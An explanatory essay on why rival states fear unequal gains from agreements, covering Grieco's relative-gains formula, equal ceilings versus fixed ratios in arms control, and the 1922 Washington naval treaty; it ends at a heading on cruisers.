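# Equal limits, fixed ratios and shared gains: designing agreements for rivals who fear falling behind

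## Why would a state refuse a deal that leaves it better off?

International agreements usually offer something to every party. A trade treaty can raise incomes on both sides of a border, and an arms treaty can save two governments the cost of a race that neither expects to win. States still reject or leave such agreements when they expect a rival to gain more. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem. A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having none, while its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its rival gets. A state has a positional concern when it worries that an agreement will weaken its position against a rival, even if both benefit.

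Negotiators have tried several designs to address that worry. Some treaties allow each side the same number of ships or missiles. Others set unequal limits in a fixed ratio such as 5:3, trade a concession on one kind of weapon for a concession on another, pay the side that would otherwise get less, or promise every party a share of what a technology yields. Versions of these designs appear in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, and many trade and environmental agreements. Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same worry in any agreement to limit it.

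### Gains that a rival can use

States worry that a partner will gain more than they do because no authority stands above them to enforce promises or protect the weak from the strong, a condition political scientists call anarchy. When two firms in one country split the profits of a joint venture two to one, the smaller partner may be content, because the law stops the larger from using its extra profit to wreck the smaller one's factory. An insecure state, the American theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote in a passage quoted in Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), has to ask "Who will gain more?", since a partner that takes two-thirds of the benefit may use its surplus to damage or destroy the other.

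*The Relative Gains Problem*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, explains that a state can spend its surplus wealth from trade on schools, parks and health care or on military technology. A state may therefore prefer no trade to a very lopsided deal. Course material from the Open University applies the idea to China and the United States, either of which might give up economic growth or a gain in trade for fear of improving the other's security position.

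A state can refuse such a deal even when neither side is hostile. Waltz attributed the refusal to each state's uncertainty about the other's future intentions and actions. Even a government that trusts its partner today has to consider how that partner's next government might act.

Two schools disagree about how widely states worry that others will gain more than they do. According to *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, a journal article on the dispute, neoliberal institutionalists think states care most about absolute gains, so they expect states to cooperate eagerly and agreements to last as long as the gains continue. Neorealists expect states to watch the distribution of power. Grieco wrote his article for the realist side. He counts among his opponents Robert Keohane, who thought relative gains get in the way only when states pursue goods such as status, and Charles Lipson, who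 expected states to worry about relative gains only in security relationships. Grieco thought this worry was present everywhere, though its strength varied.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco put the worry into a formula for U, the score that a state gives to a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k were 0, the state would care only about its own gain. As k rises, a given gap in its partner's favor counts more heavily against the deal. Grieco likens k to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which represents how strongly a state believes it must match a rival's new weapons. According to Lieshout's critique, *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Grieco keeps k above zero even between allies.

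Suppose a deal would give state A a gain of 10 and state B a gain of 6, and both get 0 without it. If B scores the deal as its own gain minus twice the gap between the two gains, its score is 6 − 2 × (10 − 6) = −2. That is worse than 0, so B refuses, and A also gets nothing. If A gives B 1 unit of its gain, the division becomes 9 and 7, B scores 7 − 2 × (9 − 7) = 3, and B accepts. If A gives B 2 units, each side gains 8 and there is no gap.

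A small transfer from A, anything over 0.4 of a unit, is enough to bring B in. Each unit A transfers raises B's score by 5, one point for the unit itself and four because the gap narrows by two units, each of which counts double.

Whether A minds paying depends on how one reads the formula, and Grieco's article supports two readings. In the passage that Lieshout quotes, a gap in a state's favour adds to its utility, although a gap against it matters more. Elsewhere in the article Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists". All of them, he writes, fear that relative gains may strengthen others, while only some want an edge for themselves. Read that way, a gap in one's own favour simply does not count, and the formula applies only when W is larger than V. With k at 2 for both states, the two readings give these scores:

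| Gains of A and B | B's score | A's score if a lead adds to it | A's score if a lead does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | −2 | 18 | 10 |
| 9 and 7 | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If a lead adds to A's score, the two scores total 16 in every row, and each unit that A passes to B lowers A's score by 5 points and raises B's by 5. A will therefore bargain over every fraction of a unit. The even split is the worst row for A, though still much better than no deal. If a lead does not count, each unit passed lowers A's score by only 1 point and still raises B's by 5. So a state that does not value being ahead can satisfy a partner that fears falling behind by giving up little.

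B accepts a deal only if its score is above zero, which requires V to be more than k/(1 + k) of W. B needs more than half of what A gets if k is 1, more than two-thirds if k is 2, and more than ten-elevenths if k is 10. In the example, B refuses 6 when A gets 10 because 6 is less than two-thirds of 10, and accepts 7 when A gets 9 because 7 is more than two-thirds of 9.

Grieco writes that a state will decline to join an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining relatively more, even when its own absolute gains are large. Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula is milder than this, because it lets a state accept a gap. The formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts the gap multiplied by k, the state's sensitivity to gaps. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the state scores 25 − 0.7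 × 35 = 0.5, so it signs a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much. Lieshout counted this against the formula as a statement of realism. If the formula is nearer the truth than Grieco's written claim, this is encouraging for anyone designing an agreement, because the gains then only have to be close enough to equal.

### How strong the worry is

The value of k, the weight a state puts on the gap in gains, is not known, so much of the argument is about when it should be large. In Lieshout's version, a state's score is a weighted average of its own gain and the difference between the two gains. The weight on the difference grows as the two states become closer in power and in geographical or political distance. A much stronger state has little to fear from a small addition to a weak partner's strength, and the weak partner will avoid provoking it. When two states are nearly equal,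 either may see any addition to the other's strength as a threat, especially if neither can form stable expectations of the other. Lieshout deduces this from realist assumptions and does not test it against cases, but it suggests that the worry about falling behind will be worst among the rivals whose agreements matter most.

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that the fear of falling behind fades as the number of competing states grows, since a state that lets one partner gain slightly more may still gain on everyone outside the deal. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a research summary on the European Union's site, argues that this result fails for public goods among many states. Robert Powell, also in 1991, traced the fear to the use of force. Where war would be too damaging to be a real option, a rival cannot easily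 use its larger gain for military advantage, so the gap matters less. Neither argument resolves the hard case of two leading powers that each take the possibility of war seriously.

### What Grieco thinks states ask for

If a state's main aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities, as Grieco maintains, it will look for agreements that roughly preserve its standing. It will want balanced gains, or compensation where they are unbalanced.

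Grieco's notes to his 1988 article point to cases among friendly states. The European Community's plan for an Economic and Monetary Union broke down between 1972 and 1976. According to the account he cites, this happened because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they carried too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the gain. The plan's successor, the European Monetary System, aimed at a better balance, and Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s. It changed its position as it grew less anxious about its share of the gains from trade with Sweden, and partly because Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would back Norwegian industrial projects. West Germany ran "offset" programmes that reduced what the United States spent in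 foreign exchange on its commitment to Europe, to ease American complaints about who was paying for the alliance.

Grieco made the same argument at greater length in his 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations*, which draws mainly on the Tokyo Round codes on non-tariff trade barriers. Milner's 1992 literature review, *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, quotes Grieco's explanation that international arrangements come under strain or collapse because they fail to achieve "a balanced sharing among partners" of gains and costs.

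These cases do show governments caring about shares in money and trade, where Lipson did not expect it. They are weaker evidence that the governments cared about their position relative to other states. A finance minister who wants more money for his own country, and doesn't care how West Germany is doing, will also complain that the division is unfair and take a subsidy. Haggling over terms looks much the same under either theory. Better evidence for Grieco would be a state that permanently gave up a worthwhile deal and could say which rival it feared.

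### When an even split is out of reach

The formula implies that positional concern alone cannot prevent a deal if the joint gain is positive, the parties can divide it as they like, and each would get nothing without the deal. If each side gets half, the gap is zero, so k drops out and both sides come out ahead. This holds for any value of k and on both readings of the formula.

When a state seems to refuse such a deal, something must be preventing an even split of the gains. The parties may be (1) unable to measure the gains, (2) unable to divide or transfer them, (3) worried that they will turn into lasting power, or (4) in dispute over the baseline from which they count gains and cuts. The success of an agreement between rivals depends on how well it handles these four problems, whether it limits battleships or computing power.

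Measurement matters because B has to know A's gain as well as its own. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* notes that observers can in theory measure absolute gains objectively, whereas relative gains are harder to assess. If B suspects that A really received 13 from the 8–8 split, B's score is 8 − 2 × 5 = −2, and it refuses a deal that is in fact equal. A may suspect the same of B. Even with good figures, the two may disagree about what is fair. Milner remarks that governments' perceptions of what is "balanced" or "equitable" are important and that scholars have studied them too little. Her larger complaint is that this literature neglects domestic politics, and those politics make gains harder to measure too. A treaty's gains go to particular industries, ministries and armed services, so a government may not be able to put a single number on its own V, let alone on its rival's W.

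Some gains cannot be divided. A state that keeps control of a strait, or a head start in a new weapon, cannot hand over a tenth of it. It can still compensate the other state with money, access to its markets or a concession elsewhere, and this can work even if some of the value is lost in the transfer. If A gives up 1 unit and only half of it reaches B, the gains change from 10 and 6 to 9 and 6.5, and B's score rises from −2 to 1.5, which is enough for B to accept. But if A has nothing to give that B values, B's score stays at −2 and there is no deal.

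In Waltz's two-to-one example, the danger is that the larger gain becomes lasting power. A gap in this year's income may be gone once both states have spent the money, but a gap in industrial or scientific capacity tends to produce further gaps. Even an equal split can create such a gap, because two states may receive the same 8 units while only one of them can build an arms industry with them. Lasting power also makes promises of compensation less reliable. Suppose that A takes the larger gain now and promises to pay B back over twenty years. B has to trust A to keep paying after A has become strong enough to stop, with no court to appeal to. B therefore has good reason to ask for its compensation at the start.

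Lieshout's strongest criticism of Grieco concerns the baseline. He argues that Grieco leaves out what will happen to a state if it refuses. Two states that face a common enemy may form an alliance even though one gains far more from it, because the other expects to be destroyed without it. With the numbers above, B will accept a score of −2 if it expects to lose 5 without a deal. A state may also refuse a division that favours it if it prefers the status quo. Governments cannot observe what would happen without the agreement, and rivals tend to forecast it differently. If A believes that B is bound to fall further behind, and B believes that it is about to catch up, the same terms will look generous to A and insulting to B.

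Rivals can disagree even about whether to compare their gains or their totals. *An Exploratory Foray into the Inclination to Cooperate* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2026) gives an example of two people who suffer only from having less than the other, which matches the defensive reading of Grieco. Working alone, they earn 6 and 12. Working together, they earn 19, and splitting the extra 1 evenly gives them 6.5 and 12.5. Once they work together, the poorer partner compares totals and feels the gap of 6. The model subtracts half of that gap, so the payoff of 6.5 is worth only 3.5 and this partner prefers to work alone and earn 6. No other division of the 19 works either, because the poorer partner would need at least 7.75, leaving the richer one at most 11.25, which is less than the 12 available alone. If they earned 22 together, they could agree, but only if the richer partner took less than half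 of the extra 4.

The result depends on the assumption that the two partners begin to compare themselves only when they start working together, which fits colleagues better than hostile states. Rival states already compare themselves. If the poorer partner already felt the gap of 6 while working alone, working alone would be worth 3 to it, and an even split of the extra, worth 3.5, would be an improvement. So rivals who have settled on "equal" terms still have to decide whether that means the same totals, the same proportion as before, or the same cuts.

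## What exactly can an agreement make equal?

Suppose state A has 100 of some weapon and its rival B has 60. Six simple rules for turning those holdings into limits give very different results.

A common ceiling sets one maximum for both sides. If A has 100 weapons and B has 60, a ceiling of 60 requires A to scrap 40 and B none. A fixed ratio sets different maximums in an agreed proportion. With a ratio of 5:3 and a limit of 50 for A, B may have 30, so A keeps its current proportional lead. An equal cut of 50% would give the same totals, but only because A and B already have weapons in a ratio of 5:3. Negotiators can write any ratio into a treaty, and it still binds the parties when they replace old weapons, whereas an equal percentage cut preserves whatever ratio exists at the time.

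Equal cuts take the same number from each side. If A has 100 units and B has 60, and each gives up 30, the gap stays at 40, but B loses half its force while A loses 30%. A freeze preserves both the gap and the ratio. A common ceiling above both sides, such as 120, requires no cuts and lets the weaker side build until it reaches parity.

| Rule | A | B | Gap | A's force as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
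| Common ceiling of 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3, A at 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Equal percentage cuts of half | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Equal cuts of 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 2.33 |
| Freeze | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.67 |
| Common ceiling of 120, if both build up to it | 120 | 120 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last row depends on what the two states do next. If A builds up to 120 and B cannot afford to build, the gap grows from 40 to 60.

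B does best under a common ceiling. A ceiling of 60 gives it parity at no expense, while a ceiling of 120 gives it parity only if it pays for 60 more weapons. A does best under equal percentage cuts if it cares about proportion, or under a freeze if it wants to keep everything it has. Halving both arsenals may suit both states if A cares about the ratio, which stays the same, and B cares about the gap, which halves. Absolute levels also matter, because if B needs 40 weapons to hold its border, halving leaves it unsafe at 30 even though the ratio has not changed.

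Each side can call its preferred rule fair. A common ceiling holds both to the same limit, equal cuts take the same number from each, and percentage cuts take the same share. *What's Fair in International Politics?*, a study of attitudes to foreign policy, separates two ideas that people conflate as fairness. Equality means the same outcome for everyone, while equity means an outcome that matches what each party has put in.

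### How the stronger and the weaker side choose

The talks on troops in Central Europe, which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened in Vienna in 1973, followed this pattern. NATO had 791,000 ground troops in the area under discussion and the Pact had 952,000, according to the CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974). NATO, as the smaller side, wanted a common ceiling, such as 700,000 each, and had made approximate parity its aim before the bargaining began (NATO, 1973). The Pact wanted both sides to cut by the same percentage or the same number.

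Under a ceiling of 700,000 soldiers for each side, NATO would have withdrawn 91,000 and the Pact 252,000. If both had instead cut by the same percentage, with NATO still falling to 700,000, the Pact would have kept about 842,000. If both had withdrawn 91,000, the Pact would have kept 861,000. The CIA wrote that the Pact's proposal would maintain the existing ratio, but cuts of equal number would have raised the Pact's advantage slightly, from 1.20 times NATO's force to 1.23.

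In August 1974 the CIA thought an agreement was likely, but the talks produced none. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two alliances could not agree whether to make equal cuts or to reduce their forces to equal levels. They also disagreed about whether limits should apply to whole alliances or to individual nations, and Washington saw no satisfactory way to verify troop cuts, so the choice between equal cuts and equal levels was one of several obstacles.

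Almost forty years earlier the United States had argued the opposite case, because it then had one of the larger forces. Japan, which had a smaller navy than the United States or Britain, asked the London naval conference for a "common upper limit". In January 1936 the chief American delegate, Davis, objected that this would make the larger navies scrap or sink many ships while the smaller ones built up to the limit (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). His government preferred to reduce all navies proportionally. President Roosevelt had also ruled out levelling up. In instructions that the U.S. State Department has published, he refused to send the Senate any new treaty "calling for larger Navies", because he believed governments had no right to seek treaties that increased armaments.

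### Choosing what to count

Before choosing a rule, the parties have to choose a unit of account, which is what the agreement counts. The CIA's figures for the two alliances in Central Europe show how much can depend on this choice.

| Unit of account | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Pact's force as a multiple of NATO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force personnel | 196,000 | 208,000 | 1.06 |
| Ground troops | 791,000 | 952,000 | 1.20 |
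| Combat aircraft | 2,000 | 3,700 | 1.85 |
| Tanks in active units | 6,000 | 16,000 | 2.67 |

A common ceiling at NATO's level would have required the Pact to cut 12,000 airmen if it applied to airmen, or 10,000 tanks if it applied to tanks. The first cut would have been a small adjustment, but the second would have removed most of an armoured force. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* criticised the Vienna talks for focusing on manpower when the imbalance in tanks and aircraft was more destabilising. Heritage, a conservative American think tank, wanted a tougher Western position, but the figures support its point that counting soldiers made the imbalance look mild.

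Changing the unit can even reverse which side is ahead. If each of A's 100 missiles carries one warhead and each of B's 60 carries three, A leads by 100 to 60 in missiles but trails by 100 to 180 in warheads. If the agreement counted warheads instead of missiles, each state would prefer the rule that the other had preferred.

American and Soviet leaders discussed several units of comparison in one conversation at Vladivostok in 1974, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed counting every missile with multiple warheads as one, whether it carried three warheads or 23. President Gerald Ford pointed out that the Soviet Union was ahead in throw weight, the load its missiles could carry, and suggested using that as the basis. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied, "We tried but nothing came out of it."

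The parties also have to decide which weapons belong in the category. In the first round of those nuclear talks, according to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet side wanted "strategic" to mean any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That would have included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers but left out Soviet weapons that could hit Paris and not New York. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* still objected in the 1980s to a Soviet definition that covered all American nuclear systems but only the long-range Soviet ones.

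Some negotiators have tried to settle the matter by counting only offensive weapons. In the 1930s Japan's Admiral Nagano refused to discuss ratios and wanted the great powers to scrap aircraft carriers. Time's *Japanese Plan* quotes him as calling carriers the most offensive of all naval weapons. Davis rejected this way of sorting warships because whether a ship is offensive depends on how a navy uses it. Each position suited the country that held it, since a power that has to cross an ocean to fight needs carriers more than one that expects to fight near home.

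### Choosing where to count from

Every rule except a common ceiling or a freely chosen ratio also needs a baseline. President Herbert Hoover's disarmament plan of June 1932 shows several ways to set one. In *Declaration by Mr. Gibson*, Gibson (1932) presented the plan to the world disarmament conference in Geneva as a cut of nearly one-third in the world's arms. Hoover held that armaments had grown up in relation to each other and that cuts should generally preserve that relation, which on its face means an equal percentage cut.

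For armies, however, Hoover exempted a "police component", the soldiers that a country needs to keep order at home. He based it on the 100,000 troops that the peace treaty had allowed Germany, a country of about 65 million people. Countries would cut one-third of their troops above that level. The White House (1932) explained the same day that the American army would not shrink because it was already far below the European standard for a police component, though the United States would join in abolishing tanks, bombers and large mobile guns.

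An exemption of this kind changes the ratio between the two forces. If A and B halve everything, A goes from 100 to 50 and B from 60 to 30, so A's force is still 1.67 times B's. If they halve only what each has above a protected 40, A goes to 70 and B to 50. A has then cut three times as much as B, and its force is 1.4 times B's.

For navies, Hoover measured the cuts from the tonnage that earlier treaties permitted. Gibson told the conference that the United States would scrap over 300,000 tons of ships and give up the right to build another 50,000, so part of the American contribution was tonnage it had not built. This baseline can favor a state that has built less than its limit. Suppose an earlier treaty allows A 100 and B 90, and B has built only 60. A one-third cut from the permitted levels takes A down to about 67, while B's new limit is 60, which it already meets.

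Under Hoover's plan, Britain and the United States were both to cut their cruiser tonnage by a quarter, but Gibson proposed calculating both cuts from Britain's treaty total of 339,000 tons. The percentage cut would therefore have given both countries the same limit of about 254,000 tons.

### Why equal numbers attract agreement

Negotiators can choose among many rules, units and baselines, but the economist Thomas Schelling thought they would be drawn to a few outcomes. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls an outcome a focal point if it stands out so clearly that each party expects the other to expect it. He asked 40 people to each claim part of $100 without communicating with their partner. If the two partners' claims added up to more than $100, both would get nothing. Thirty-six of them claimed exactly $50.

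He then gave people a similar problem with incomes attached. Two people who earned $100 and $150 had to share a tax bill of $25, again without communicating. Most now chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split, because the incomes no longer stood out. Equal shares and proportional shares can both be focal points, and the figures in front of the bargainers influence which one they notice. A state that wants a fixed ratio therefore has reason to put present force levels first on the agenda, while one that wants parity has reason to introduce many other considerations alongside them.

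Schelling argued that negotiators face a related difficulty even though they can talk to each other. Each would usually accept slightly worse terms than those on the table and suspects the same of the other, so both need a place to stop. Someone who retreats from a demand for 60 per cent can hold firm at 50. If he goes to 49, the other side will expect him to keep retreating. In the same way, B can defend a limit of 60 for each side more easily than a limit of 62 for A and 58 for B. Schelling noticed that long bargaining over complicated formulas often ends in equal shares, shares proportional to some common quantity, or shares from an earlier and logically irrelevant deal. A total ban has the same advantage. The belligerents in the Second World War refrained from using gas, and a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much and where.

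Schelling called his sample informal, and his players had no armies or history. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a later paper on such experiments, notes that the equal split stands out most when the sum is fixed. If some agreements produce more in total than others, the largest total may stand out instead, as may details such as who the players are. Rival states differ in many such details, including the size of their existing forces.

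Equality is also easy to defend at home. Ford told Brezhnev that any agreement without "equivalence" would be politically impossible in the United States, and that he needed the same total of 2,400 for both sides. Kissinger added that 120 of the extra American missiles would be inferior and could not be used against the Soviet Union, but that for internal reasons Washington had to show it had reached equal levels. Kissinger had reason to play down new missiles to the Soviets, but his remark still suggests that the matching figure had a value of its own.

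A fixed ratio lacks this advantage, because the treaty has to state openly that one party may have less than another. A and B would hold 50 and 30 whether they halved their forces or signed a 5:3 ratio. Under the percentage cut, each would promise to give up half, whereas the ratio would openly limit B to three-fifths of A's forces, however much B grew. Time described an American and British wish to extend the 5:5:3 naval ratio to every class of ship as "keeping Japan permanently inferior". A New Zealand newspaper of 1936, in the archive Papers Past, wrote of Japan's "rooted objection to ratios". Davis replied that a common upper limit was itself a ratio, set at parity. This was arithmetically correct but did not answer Japan's objection to a lower rank.

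### Equal limits, equal burdens and equal security

Parties who reject equal limits usually appeal to another kind of equality, such as equality of burdens, meaning comparable sacrifices. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines justice in nuclear arms control as an equitable distribution of benefits and burdens. She thinks it matters even in questions of national survival because states increasingly accept that they cannot achieve nuclear security alone. Parties can disagree about what counts as an equal burden. Time reported on an interwar scheme in which great powers might cut their arms by half and small ones by a quarter, on the view that a larger state should bear a proportionally larger cut. Under that scheme A would go to 50 and B to 45, so unequal cuts would produce nearly equal limits. NATO's plan for Central Europe had a similar effect. In its first phase the United States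 would withdraw about 29,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union about 68,000, along with 1,700 tanks.

Equality of security means that each party is as safe as the other after the agreement, which can require unequal limits. Suppose A must keep 30 of its weapons in a distant region. Under a common ceiling of 60, A could use only 30 against B's 60. A would need a limit of 90, a ratio of 3:2, to match B where they face each other. B may object that A could bring the distant 30 home in a crisis and then have 90 against B's 60.

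The American government took A's side of this argument in the 1930s. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) contrasted "equality of security" with "equality of armament" when Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. Davis later listed what a country's defence depends on besides ships, including land and air forces, fortifications, distance from other powers and the overseas possessions it has to protect. He told the conference that "equal armaments do not insure equal security" and that geography could not be changed. By his reasoning, a Japanese navy as large as the American one would have been far stronger than Japan needed in its own waters.

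In the nuclear talks of the 1970s, the Soviet Union appealed to geography. The United States had aircraft stationed close to Soviet borders, while the Soviet Union had no equivalent bases near the United States. Brezhnev also complained to Ford at Vladivostok that French missiles could reach the Soviet Union but not the United States. Soviet negotiators stressed equal security and repeatedly raised factors that they said favoured the other side, according to the Nautilus Institute's *An Evaluation of Soviet Strategic Naval Objectives*. In June 1973 the two governments agreed to recognise each other's "equal security" interests, in principles reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The SALT II treaty of 1979 adopted the fuller Soviet formula, "the principle of equality and equal security" (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic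 Offensive Arms*).

The formula joins two standards that can conflict. Equality alone means the same number of missiles for each side, while equal security could justify more for the side with more enemies or worse geography. A government can invoke whichever standard suits it. Inspectors can count missiles, but each state judges its own security. According to a Los Angeles Times commentary (1986), both powers redefined their terms to suit themselves and were even less likely to agree on equal security than on equality in arms. In practice they set numerical limits. According to a Reagan Library history, Moscow dropped its demand to include American weapons based in Western Europe and accepted equal totals at Vladivostok. The treaty then mentioned equal security in its preamble, which did not change how many launchers either side could keep.

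## Why did the fixed naval ratios of 1922 hold at first and then fail?

In February 1922, at the end of a conference in Washington, Japan agreed to a battleship limit three-fifths as large as the American and British limits. Tadashi Nakatani, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, calls the agreement the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on the great powers' largest warships. The parties kept to it for more than a decade, but in 1936 Japan, which had the lowest limit of the three leading navies, rejected naval ratios and walked out.

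### Hughes's opening offer

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were racing to build warships. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties, Britain had laid down the huge battlecruiser *Hood*, Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history. President Warren Harding wanted to offer naval cuts drastic enough to prove his good faith, so that Congress would pay for a race if the other powers refused.

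His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, made that offer on the conference's first day, 12 November 1921. He proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The three powers would also scrap 66 ships totaling 1,878,043 tons, the Associated Press (1921) reported. The United States would keep 18 capital ships of 500,650 tons, Britain 22 of 604,450 and Japan 10 of 299,700. When the powers later replaced old ships, the limits would be 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and, according to The Spectator (1921), 300,000 for Japan.

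Hughes took existing strength as his baseline, but the result depended on how he counted unfinished ships. He counted each one in proportion to the work already done. He told his ambassador in Tokyo by telegram that this gave Japan nearer 50 than 60 per cent of American strength, so an offer of 60 per cent was "very liberal" (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5.

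Unfinished ships probably account for much of the difference. The United States offered to scrap six battlecruisers and seven battleships that were still under construction, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Counting those ships, even in part, raised the American total and lowered Japan's strength relative to it. Under the Japanese count, a freeze at existing strength would have given Japan the 70 per cent it wanted and left Britain almost 50 per cent stronger than the United States.

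Hughes was the first to present precise tonnages, which Nakatani describes as an "anchor" for the rest of the conference. Hughes also refused to discuss what each country needed, arguing that giving Japan a higher ratio because of its "national needs" would return the powers to competitive building.

The final limits were slightly higher than his offer, so some accounts give 500,000 tons for the United States and others 525,000. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from the Foreign Relations of the United States series, limits replacement tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The British government's copy, published by the FCDO (1924), has the same figures. Aircraft carriers had separate limits of 135,000 tons for each of the two largest navies and 81,000 for Japan, again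 60 per cent.

### Sixty per cent or seventy

Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of its opponent's strength to win a war near home in the western Pacific. Nakatani writes that the American navy's estimate was much the same, so it wanted to hold Japan to 60 per cent. A ratio that made one navy confident of winning made the other expect to lose, and a compromise at 65 per cent would have left both unsure. The ten percentage points in dispute came to 52,500 tons under the final limits, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

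Two Japanese admirals disagreed about whether to accept the 60 per cent limit. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, told Hughes he believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but he wanted good relations with the United States and worried about the cost of a naval race. He also understood that a treaty would shrink the American fleet. Kato Kanji, a vice admiral, saw the limit as a defeat and swore that "war with America starts today!"

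The minister's case was strong because Japan would probably have done worse without a treaty. If Hughes was even roughly right about the ships under construction, the United States had only to finish its programme to push Japan below 60 per cent, and it could then afford to keep building. This fits Lieshout's point about baselines, that a state may accept an unequal deal if it expects a larger gap without one. The Americans also knew how much Japan might concede, because their codebreakers were reading Japanese cables that confirmed press reports from Tokyo about the terms needed for agreement on 10:10:6.

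Kato Tomosaburo still had to defend the terms at home. According to minutes that an American official read aloud at a 1936 meeting, which the U.S. State Department has published, he asked Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, how he could justify 60 per cent to his own people. One of the two problems he stressed was the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes's plan would have scrapped as unfinished. Kato said it had steamed 500 miles under its own power and entered service two days before.

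Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a popular ship, and scrapped more of its older ships. To preserve the ratio, the other two navies had to gain ships too. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the Americans completed two battleships that were already over 90 per cent finished, and Britain, which had none under construction, won the right to build two new ones. The limits rose by 5 per cent for all three navies, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 tons for Japan, so the ratio on paper did not change.

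### The ban on new fortifications

Kato's other problem was American bases in the Pacific. He told Hughes that news of fortifications on the American islands always caused alarm in Japan, and asked for a freeze on fortifications at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would not fortify Formosa (now Taiwan), the nearby Pescadores or Oshima. An American fleet would arrive weaker if it crossed the ocean without a forward supply base, so the freeze would improve Japan's chances in battle without adding any ships to its navy.

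Hughes doubted at first that Americans would accept limits on fortifying their own territory. He suggested letting either country fortify if it gave notice, after which the other could end the whole naval agreement and build ships. He later agreed to consider a freeze on fortifications if Japan accepted the naval limits and a treaty to respect each other's Pacific islands.

Article XIX of the naval treaty barred new bases and stronger coastal defences in the listed territories, but the United States could still fortify Hawaii, despite Kato's request. Britain accepted the freeze at Hong Kong and on its Pacific islands east of 110° east. That line left out Singapore, where Britain later relied on a major base.

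Americans disagreed about how much they had given up by accepting the clause. Some retired officers protested that it left the navy unable to protect the Philippines or defeat Japan. An American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), thought the Japanese had come with a larger plan, and called the argument over 60 or 70 per cent "a cloud of dust" to hide it. Others thought the United States had given up little. At the 1936 meeting the army's General Embick called the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral Standley pointed out that the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them. If they were right, the clause was an efficient side payment, because Japan gained more from it than the United States gave up. But Norman Davis, who led the American delegation in the 1930s, told the same meeting that his country had surrendered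 its superiority in the Pacific in return for a promise of political stability.

### What parity gave Britain and the United States

Britain gave up having the world's largest navy and accepted equality with the United States, falling by the Japanese count from 147 per cent of American strength to 100. But many of its ships were becoming obsolete, and Nakatani writes that continuing the race was Britain's worst option because it could only have finished third. The treaty also left total cruiser tonnage unlimited, and Britain relied on cruisers to guard the long sea routes of its empire.

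The United States gained formal naval equality with Britain, which it would otherwise have had to build more ships to reach. It had the money, but Congress was under pressure to spend less, and Senator William Borah was trying to stop battleship construction by cutting the navy's funds. Britain also ended its alliance with Japan, so the American navy no longer had to plan for facing the two together.

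Britain and the United States did not start with exact parity. Once both had completed their new ships, Britain would have 20 capital ships totaling 558,950 tons and the United States 18 totaling 525,850. An American officer complained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* that Britain's advantage amounted to almost a whole ship, and that the two navies would be equal only after they had replaced their old vessels. The signatories had agreed on a final ratio and let each navy approach it as its ships aged.

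### Why the limits held in the 1920s

The parties scrapped ships as the treaty required, and their finance ministers cut naval budgets. Compliance was easy to judge because the treaty named the ships each power could keep and set deadlines for destroying the rest. A navy had to strip a condemned ship of its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments within six months, and sink it, break it up or turn it into a target within eighteen. Secretly building a new battleship would have been hard, because construction took years and occupied a large shipyard.

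Admirals in all three countries thought their governments had compromised national safety. They could not all have lost ground to one another, so the fear of falling behind was mistaken in at least one country. The treaty survived because civilian governments wanted the savings and could overrule their navies.

### The race moves to cruisers

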